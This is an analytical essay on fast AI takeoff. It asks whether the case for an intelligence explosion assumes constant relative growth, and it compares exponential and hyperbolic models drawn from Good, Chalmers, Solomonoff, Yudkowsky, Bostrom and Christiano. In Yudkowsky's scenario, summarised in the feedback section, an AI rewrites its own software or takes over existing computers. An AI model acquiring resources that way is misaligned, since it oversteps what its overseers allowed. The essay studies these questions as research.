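# Constant relative growth in intelligence: why the case for fast AI takeoff is said to assume it, and whether the assumption is justified

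## What would constant relative growth in intelligence mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until machine intelligence is far beyond the human level. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff is one that is short compared with the time society needs to react. People who argue for a fast takeoff often picture intelligence growing by a fixed proportion at each step. This is constant relative growth, better known as exponential growth. The assumption can mean several different things, some of which would not produce a fast takeoff.

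### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with at least the latent intelligence of the infant Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent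 machine within the twentieth century.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out this reasoning in *The Singularity*. If humans can build a system more intelligent than any human, that system should also be able to build one significantly more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, and so on. If the chain continues, it eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

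Good assumes only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better, and an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Chalmers raises the possibility that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains total about 21%, so no machine would ever be much smarter than the first, even though each is smarter than its maker. Good's premises also don't specify how long each improvement takes, and large improvements that arrive a century apart would hardly count as an explosion. The case for a fast takeoff therefore needs further assumptions about the size of the improvements and the time between them, and constant relative growth is one candidate.

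### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined the speed of a takeoff by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to vastly more intelligent than present-day humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of competing usages, reports that in his scheme a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

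In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking at world output instead. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, a one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years. AI Impacts looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. It searched historical estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling up to four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

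The two definitions can disagree about the same events. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually but contributes little to the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI accounts for a millionth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output barely changes for about five years. Then, once AI output is one eighth the size of the rest, total output doubles within a year, without having previously doubled over four years. Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew for years at a constant relative rate.

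### Relative and absolute growth

A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 has constant relative growth, because it gains 100% at each step. One that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 has constant absolute growth: it gains one unit at each step, and its percentage gain drops from 100 to 50. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that talk of "accelerating" intelligence slides between the two. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since the increments get bigger. In relative terms it does not accelerate at all. (Percentages also presuppose a scale with a true zero, and whether intelligence has such a scale is a separate problem.)

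One equation covers both cases and a good deal besides:

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose capability grows according to dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the level of capability, t is time, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed of growth by 2^p. Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, kA^(p−1), which stays constant as A rises only if p is exactly 1. The relative growth rate falls as A rises if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1.

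The curves below all start at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10% a year.

| p | A after t years | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 + 0.1t | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 9,990 |
| 1/2 (quadratic) | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | 612 |
| 1 (exponential) | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 69 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2.00 | 10.00 | no value | just under 10 |

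After five years, the first three curves are still within about 10% of one another, so they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Over a thousandfold gain, they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The missing value in the last row is the peculiarity of every exponent above 1. To find how long the climb takes, note that a small gain dA takes a time dA/(kA^p), and add up those times from the starting level A₀ to infinity. For p of 1 or less the sum is infinite. For p above 1 it is finite, and the curve reaches infinity at the date

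t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)k)

With the numbers in the table and p = 2, that is ten years. Under this hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings fit within the ten years.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* explains that the exact date they gave, Friday 13 November, was mostly a joke. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) argues that a finite blow-up date marks the point by which something outside the model must have taken over, and that the model may still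 describe the years before that point quite well. A good fit today therefore doesn't guarantee that the curve will continue.

The power A^p is also only one convenient choice of formula. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through alternatives such as dA/dt = A log A, where the relative growth rate rises without limit but A is still finite at every date. The same is true of Ord's example of a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, if that pattern continued. Rising percentages alone therefore don't establish that growth is hyperbolic.

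Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge, because the slightest deviation changes what happens in the long run. How much that matters depends on how much intelligence grows. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 as before, a thousandfold gain takes about 100 years if p = 0.9, 69 years if p = 1 and 50 years if p = 1.1. These differences are real, but far smaller than the difference between never becoming infinite and becoming infinite by a certain date.

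### Exponential growth can be slow

Any of these shapes can be fast or slow. Thorstad gives the arithmetic for the exponential case. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which on Bostrom's timescale is at best on the border between a moderate takeoff and a slow one. Doubling every month would bring the same gain in ten months, and doubling every hour would bring it in ten hours. All four cases are constant relative growth at different rates, and assuming that the rate is constant does not tell us how high it is.

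Hyperbolic growth can also be slow for a long time. If the p = 2 curve starts at 0.1% a year instead of 10%, it blows up only after a thousand years.

On Christiano's definition, an economy that keeps growing at 3% a year never has a slow or a fast takeoff, because it doubles only about every 23 years. If world output instead followed the p = 2 hyperbola, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so an eight-year doubling would be followed by doublings of four years, two years and one year. The four-year doubling would end before the one-year doubling began, so this would count as a slow takeoff even though growth was heading for infinity. A fast takeoff in this sense requires a more abrupt change of pace than this smooth curve has.

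### Per year, per generation or per unit of research

Saying that intelligence grows by a constant percentage is incomplete without saying per what. Different writers on takeoff commonly have one of three answers in mind.

The simplest meaning is that intelligence grows by a fixed percentage per calendar year. This is ordinary exponential growth, p = 1, and its speed depends on the percentage. The claim covers only the outcome, not who or what does the research, so it can be true even if humans do all of it.

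A second possibility is a fixed percentage per generation of AI systems, each one being, say, 10% more intelligent than the system that designed it. This is the natural way to put numbers on Good's chain of machines. It takes about 73 such generations to reach a thousandfold gain. How many years that means depends on the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop in which one system helps to produce the next. Suppose the first generation takes a year:

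- If every later generation also takes a year, growth is exponential and the thousandfold gain arrives after about 73 years.
- If each generation takes 10% longer than the one before, because better systems are harder to build, the longer waits exactly cancel the larger gains. Capability then rises along a straight line, and a thousandfold gain takes about 10,000 years.
- If each generation, being 10% more capable, also works 10% faster, the times add up to only eleven years however many generations there are, and capability follows a hyperbola.

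The premise about intelligence is the same in all three cases. The last has a well-known precursor in a 1985 argument by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI takes over the research behind the doublings, each doubling takes two years of the machines' own working time, which is less calendar time as the machines speed up. The doublings then take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other, and then combines them. If each machine could build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two subjective years, and the pattern never broke, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. The four-year deadline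 comes entirely from the shrinking generation time, not from the 10% gain. Ord proves more generally that if generation time has any minimum, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation.

Growth can also be measured per unit of research effort, so that a given amount of work, such as a thousand researcher-years, always raises capability by the same percentage. With a constant research workforce, this again gives exponential growth over time, and with a growing workforce, growth is faster than exponential. If AI systems do the research, and the amount they do each year is proportional to their capability A, then both the gain from each unit of effort and the number of units per year are proportional to A. Growth then follows dA/dt = kA², whose solution becomes infinite at a finite time.

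So someone who assumes that each unit of research effort raises capability by the same percentage, and that this stays true once AI takes over the research, has assumed hyperbolic growth, perhaps without noticing. Growth would stay exponential over calendar time only if each unit of effort added the same absolute amount of capability, which is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

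## What do proponents of fast takeoff assume about growth?

Most of the well-known arguments for a fast takeoff assume that intelligence grows by a constant percentage with each generation of machines or each unit of research, but seldom by a constant percentage per year. Because the machines get through generations or research more quickly as they improve, growth over calendar time is faster than exponential. Some writers don't assume any particular growth law. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* helped popularise the word "singularity", expected only that superhuman intelligences would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

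### A steady rate of progress from faster researchers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the computing power that a dollar buys, which was doubling about every four years through the work of at most several thousand scientists and engineers. Solomonoff assumed that the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to the number of people doing this work, so if artificial researchers doubled that number, computing power per dollar would double every two years instead.

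The model has two equations:

(1/x) dx/dt = ac

dc/dt = Rx

Here x is computing power per dollar and c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together. Both start at 1. The constant a is about 0.17 per year, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and R = 1 means a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community.

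The first equation is constant relative growth per unit of research. The second lets cheaper computing enlarge the research community. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the squared term dominates, so the research community ends up following a p = 2 hyperbola. It reaches infinity after four to five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold increases that time less than fivefold.

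Solomonoff roughly estimated that in 1985, hardware with the computing power of a human brain might have cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives the 11 years. Under these equations, the research community needs almost ten years to grow tenfold and only about one more to grow a hundredfold.

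He did not believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations fail as the date approaches. He did think growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years was very likely. He openly acknowledged that his argument was weakest in assuming computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

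The tidier version of the argument, with its four-year deadline, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He set it out in a few lines in November 1996 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He went straight from a doubling every two years to a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning years of the researchers' own working time.

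The four years are the sum S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. After twenty subjective years, the machines have doubled their speed ten times and run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, while slightly less than four calendar years have passed. If they could use each small gain in speed immediately, without waiting for a full doubling, their speed would become infinite sooner, after 2/ln 2 or about 2.9 calendar years.

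In the machine's subjective time, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of two years. It is hyperbolic only when measured in calendar time, because each subjective year takes less calendar time than the last.

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that it would take longer, even for smarter beings. He replied that the only thing needed was "recursive Moore's Law", not extra smartness. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) Hanson objected that computer power is not smartness, and that the doubling per subjective year needed a more detailed argument. Another participant answered the first objection by saying that once machines are as intelligent as humans, greater speed alone would be enough.

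The doubling per subjective year is harder to defend. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so the historical record fits both a doubling every two calendar years and a doubling every two years of research time. Yudkowsky's inference is sound only if thinking time limited progress and the amount of research per year held steady while chips improved. The amount of research did not hold steady, since keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more labour and capital, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. Yudkowsky later marked as obsolete a 1996 article containing the same argument, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses arguing from hardware trends.

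The speed argument also needs less than a constant percentage. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarises, noticed that the speed-up from one generation to the next can shrink. Suppose every generation needs the same amount of subjective time to design its successor, and the first takes a year:

- If the nth generation runs n times as fast as the first, the design times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no infinity at a finite date.
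- If the nth generation runs n² times as fast, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the whole series is over in about 1.64 years.

With the n² speed-up, the gain from one generation to the next falls from 300% at the first step to 2% at the hundredth, and keeps falling towards zero. Speed still passes every finite level in under two years. Constant relative growth per generation is therefore sufficient for a speed explosion but not necessary.

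### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers counts generations of machines and leaves the clock mostly out of it. He calls a system more intelligent than any human "AI+". Let AI₁ be the first such system, let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is, by definition, a system that AIₙ created and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument then has three premises:

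1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, then, absent defeaters, there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.

A "defeater" is anything that prevents a system from using its abilities, such as a war, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban. A designer that isn't good enough does not count as one.

The chain can reach superintelligence without intelligence growing by a constant percentage. Chalmers introduces δ as a difference in intelligence and later suggests treating it as a ratio, with superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, since 1.1^48 is about 97 and 1.1^49 is about 107. If each machine instead adds a fixed amount equal to a tenth of the first designer's intelligence, the chain still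 reaches that level, but it takes 990 generations, about twenty times as many.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Chalmers supports with the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his formal version, G is a system's level of intelligence and G′ is the highest level it can build. If one system has 10% more G than another, the thesis implies that it has at least 10% more G′.

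Chalmers derives a constant percentage gain per generation from two other claims, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence and that humans can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. If human intelligence is 1 and humans can build a machine at 1.1, that machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its makers. It can therefore build something at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they could build, which puts the second machine at 1.21 or higher. The third can reach at least 1.331, and after n generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ. The rate is a minimum because the thesis allows design ability to grow more than proportionately.

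The size of that minimum depends on how well humans do at the first step. If their best machine is 1% better than they are, a hundredfold gain at that rate takes 463 generations.

In Chalmers's example of failure, intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total gain of about 21%. Almost exactly the same thing would happen if design ability rose only with the square root of intelligence. More generally, if design ability is proportional to intelligence raised to a power q below 1, and the first gain is 10%, intelligence can never exceed its starting level multiplied by 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − q).

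| q | First three gains | Highest level reachable | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | no limit | 49 |
| 0.99 | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | about 13,800 times the start | 66 |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9.0%, 8.0% | 2.6 times the start | never |
| 0.5 | 10%, 4.9%, 2.4% | 1.21 times the start | never |

Growth therefore has to be close to proportional, but not strictly so. If the first gain is 10%, a hundredfold gain is possible only if q is at least about 0.98. A larger first gain allows a lower q. If the first machine is twice as intelligent as its makers, a q of 0.85 is just about enough.

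Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only within some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but expects that a 10% gain in ability will lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His evidence is thin, chiefly a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He also concedes that the argument would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence.

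Chalmers returned to the proportionality thesis in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller increases may converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of the series rules this out, because each step must be at least δ. This is correct but doesn't settle much, since McDermott could instead say that at some point no machine will be able to take a step of that size. Chalmers acknowledged that the dispute would then be about the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it, and thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the issues it raises.

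In the same reply, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher put to him at a talk in Berkeley. Let a superteacher be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". The wording follows Good's almost exactly, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests, as one explanation, that proportionality probably fails for teaching, so a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Whether designing AI differs in this respect is a factual question, and Good does not address it in his argument.

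Chalmers says only this about timing: superintelligence would follow AI+ "soon after", which he conservatively takes to mean within decades, because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. Thorstad lists him among those who model an intelligence explosion as exponential growth, but that description fits only if all generations take equally long.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* works with rates of change instead of generations:

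rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, treats the equation as true by definition, so any prediction has to come from further assumptions about how the two quantities change.

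At first, the people building the system supply the effort to improve it. Bostrom calls the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement "crossover". The guide uses Google's search engine to illustrate how far an ordinary useful technology is from that point. If Google makes the search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. This feedback loop makes the company's next improvements come only 1.0005 times as fast.

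Well past crossover, outside effort hardly matters. If a system that is twice as intelligent also does twice as much design work, optimization power is proportional to intelligence I, and in suitable units the equation becomes

dI/dt = I / recalcitrance

If recalcitrance is a constant r, this becomes dI/dt = I/r, so intelligence grows exponentially over calendar time at a relative rate of 1/r. Each unit of effort adds the same *absolute* amount of intelligence, and growth compounds only because effort increases.

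Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works out what happens when recalcitrance changes with intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I² (apart from a constant), and growth is hyperbolic.

Bostrom's best-known numerical example uses the falling case. He supposes that, before the system can contribute much to its own design, a roughly constant effort doubles its capacity every 18 months, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with improvements in software. Going from 100 units to 200 then takes no more effort than going from 1 to 2, so the effort needed per unit must be falling as 1/I. In the figures that Thorstad reports, once the system starts to work on itself,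 its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold just before 18 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

These figures fit the equation

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

with time in months and I starting at 1. In the bracket, the 1 is the constant effort of the outside team and the I is the system's own. Without the system's contribution, I would simply double every 18 months for ever. So the example begins with constant relative growth per calendar year under human effort, reads it as a constant percentage per unit of effort, and then lets the system supply more and more of the effort. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had made the same move with computing.

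The speed of takeoff depends heavily on falling recalcitrance. Suppose the outside team alone would again need 18 months to take the system from 1 to 2, but each further unit takes as much effort as the first. With the system's help, the first doubling takes 7.3 months, almost the same as before, but a thousandfold gain takes more than nine years instead of less than 18 months. An observer would have trouble telling the two processes apart during the first doubling.

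Bostrom presents the 18-month doubling as a supposition, and Hoffman notes that he also mentions the increasing resources going into chips, which undercut the inference that recalcitrance is falling. His wider case doesn't depend on any particular growth curve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he argues that optimization power is likely to increase once AI reaches human level, partly because success attracts money and talent, and that this alone could bring about a fast or moderate takeoff. Recalcitrance might also drop for reasons unrelated to steady compounding. Someone might find a last missing insight, a project might buy far more hardware, or a system that had just learned to read well might absorb the contents of the internet. These are one-off gains, so the argument as reconstructed in *Superintelligence 6* still needs a premise that recalcitrance will not grow much after crossover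 to get from them to superintelligence.

### Do advocates expect exponential growth?

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth, a self-described interested outsider, thought the main reason to worry about superintelligent AI while it still seemed far off was the possibility of an intelligence explosion at an exponential pace. He thought very few people expected intelligence to become infinite at a finite date, even in theory, and he read "singularity" as a metaphor for exponential growth. In his own toy model, growth was exponential only if AI research had no diminishing returns at all, which he thought unlikely.

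Paul Christiano replied that few advocates of AI safety believed in exponential growth. He said many more expected growth to be faster than exponential, at least until limits on energy and raw materials slowed it. He thought this forecast was reasonable because the long history of technology looks more hyperbolic than exponential.

Roth and Christiano also disagreed about what "no diminishing returns" means. In Roth's model, it means that every unit of research adds the same absolute amount of intelligence, which is what Bostrom calls constant recalcitrance. Christiano thought it was nearly as natural to assume that each doubling of efficiency takes the same amount of effort. In his experience, a clever trick more often improves efficiency by 10% than by one unit. Roth accepted that his feedback loop was more plausible if breakthroughs multiply what came before, and said he hadn't thought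 of this.

Christiano's remark about what most advocates believe was a well-informed insider's impression, not a survey result, but the texts largely support it. Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's arguments and Bostrom's worked example all lead to hyperbolic growth. Thorstad, who criticizes all these arguments, also finds that hyperbolic growth is the most common model. Roth's reading fits Bostrom's constant-recalcitrance case, and it fits Chalmers's chain if every generation takes the same time.

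*CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, a more recent set of university course notes, describes both exponential and hyperbolic growth as repeated multiplication of intelligence by the same factor. Each multiplication takes a fixed time in exponential growth, but takes less time as intelligence rises in hyperbolic growth. The notes describe the hyperbolic case as the most concerning.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar assumption in a scenario that Ord considers quite plausible. AI improves by a constant factor each time round the loop, and the loop gets shorter as machines take over the work from people. While the loop is getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential. Once it cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than human researchers had sustained. Growth eventually levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

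Some forecasters no longer take acceleration for granted. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought models AI that has taken over research on its own software while the supply of computing hardware stays the same. Forethought gives a 60% probability that progress would then accelerate. It estimates about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would fit into a single year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more would.

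The case for fast takeoff can therefore fairly be said to assume constant relative growth per generation or per unit of research, but mostly not per year. Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and, in his example, Bostrom use a constant yearly percentage to describe progress while humans are still doing the research, and they expect AI to break that pattern. The objections that exponential growth can be slow and that an exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence do little to weaken their case. Evidence that the same amount of research produces a smaller percentage gain each time would weaken it much more.

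## Why does proportional growth look like the natural default?

Writers on takeoff have offered several reasons to expect each generation of machines, or each unit of research, to bring the same percentage gain. Feedback loops tend to grow exponentially, discoveries seem to multiply one another, and computer chips and economies have long records of steady percentage growth. Chalmers adds an example from the early history of computing, and Yudkowsky adds one from the evolution of the human brain. But some of these support growth slower than a constant percentage, and others support faster growth.

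### Feedback and the nuclear pile

When the output of a process is also its input, growth is often exponential, as with money at compound interest. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. (This k is unrelated to the constant k in dA/dt = kA^p.) If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

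Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough alone to bring k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times as fast with the same k, because each generation of neutrons would have followed the last much sooner.

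Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent of k would be for an AI that reinvests its improvements in further improvement, and sketches three outcomes:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. If 1,000 units of work buy 6.908 units of improvement, and the AI adds those to its work, the total rises to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing.
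- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI joins an economy that is already growing exponentially and gradually speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With k far above 1 and a short generation time, there is an "intelligence explosion". The AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

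Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and it would be a weak one. The number of neutrons grows exponentially because later neutrons are identical to earlier ones and meet much the same uranium, so k stays constant. This is a reasonable model of copying an AI system, since a thousand copies can do about a thousand times as much work as one if there are computers to run them on and the work can be divided. It is a worse model of improving the system, because each step changes what has to be improved next. Feedback can explain why growth sustains itself, but the percentage growth rate stays constant only if k and the generation time do too.

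Other writers on takeoff use "returns above one" differently. In economic models of AI research, returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and their research input is proportional to their efficiency, growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. When r is one half, efficiency grows linearly but still passes every finite level eventually, so evidence that r is below 1 is not evidence of a fizzle in Yudkowsky's sense.

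### Do discoveries multiply?

Christiano's point to Roth, that a clever trick more often raises efficiency by 10% than by a fixed amount, doesn't depend on feedback, and it is often true of computer programs. A trick that lets a program skip a tenth of its steps saves a tenth of the running time, whether the program takes an hour or a minute. Because the gains compound, ten tricks that each raise efficiency by 10% raise it about 2.6-fold rather than doubling it. Such tricks are also worth more when there is more to improve. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a ten-million-dollar company but a great one for a billion-dollar company.

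The gains multiply like this only if each discovery improves the whole process. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Suppose each discovery doubles the speed of the part they can improve. The first discovery makes the whole process 82% faster, and the next four make it 69%, 53%, 36% and 22% faster. The overall percentage gain approaches zero even though each discovery speeds up its own part by the same factor.

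People also often argue that growth is exponential because inventions help people make further inventions. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) gives the example of a microscope that leads to new molecules, which lead to better health. The chain ends there. For growth to be exponential, the new molecules would have to help people build better microscopes, which would lead to more new molecules, and so on. AI research does have a loop of this kind, since AI systems can write code and run experiments for their successors, though how strong the loop is remains a separate question.

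Christiano's claim was about efficiency, meaning work done per unit of cost. A 10% gain in efficiency means the same work costs about 9% less, and the savings can pay for more copies of a system or longer runs. It is much less clear whether this makes AI 10% more *intelligent*. Yudkowsky thinks more minds generally help less than larger or faster ones, which help less than better-designed ones. He says no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. If he is right, a long series of 10% efficiency gains might add little intelligence, while a single change in design might add a great deal. The argument that discoveries multiply supports proportional improvement in speed and cost fairly well, which may be enough for a speed explosion, but it doesn't give much support for proportional growth in intelligence.

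### Moore's law as a precedent

Anyone who extends the steady doublings of computing past human-level AI needs a view about what caused them. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about this in 2001. Kurzweil's chart showed computing power staying on its historical trend even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the capability of the minds improving them.

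Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. This seems right, since the *yearly* percentage would stay the same through such a large change in the researchers only by coincidence.

Moore's law is not a clean example of constant percentage growth per unit of research either. In the figures Thorstad cites, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Philippon notes that the number of transistors added per researcher still rose a great deal, because each doubling added so many more than the one before. He concludes that Moore's law is probably "better than linear but worse than exponential".

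Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose by a factor of 18 over that period, so the number of transistors added per year per unit of research rose by a factor of about 165,000. That number therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip raised to a power of about 0.8. The power would be 0 if each unit of research added a constant number of transistors and 1 if it added a constant percentage.

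### Does the economy grow exponentially?

Economic growth looks like an even better precedent, because economists have assumed since at least Robert Solow's work in the 1950s that technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. They usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Philippon finds that TFP instead rises by a constant amount each year. With US TFP in 1947 set to 1, the increase has been about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at the start, but half that by the time TFP had doubled, about 40 years later.

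In his simplest test, two imaginary forecasters, George and Daniela, look in 1983 at US data going back to 1947. George fits an exponential curve and Daniela fits a straight line, and both fit the data equally well. George's forecast for the years to 2019 turns out far too high, and he wonders why productivity has slowed. Daniela's forecast is much closer, and she sees no long-term slowdown to explain. In data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts have errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Even in Taiwan, TFP closely followed a straight line as it rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

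Philippon also asks what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s, which followed the spread of electricity, had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, the head start compounds, and output per hour today would be twice as high, which he finds implausible. Under additive growth, it would be about 15% higher.

*Report likelihood ratios* criticized Philippon's paper for not reporting how probable the data are under each model, which a direct comparison requires. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) made such a comparison in *Is Growth Additive?* They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, then updated the weights according to how well each model forecast US productivity ten years ahead. The additive model's weight stayed at around 10% until the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100% and, apart from a short dip in the 2000s, stayed there.

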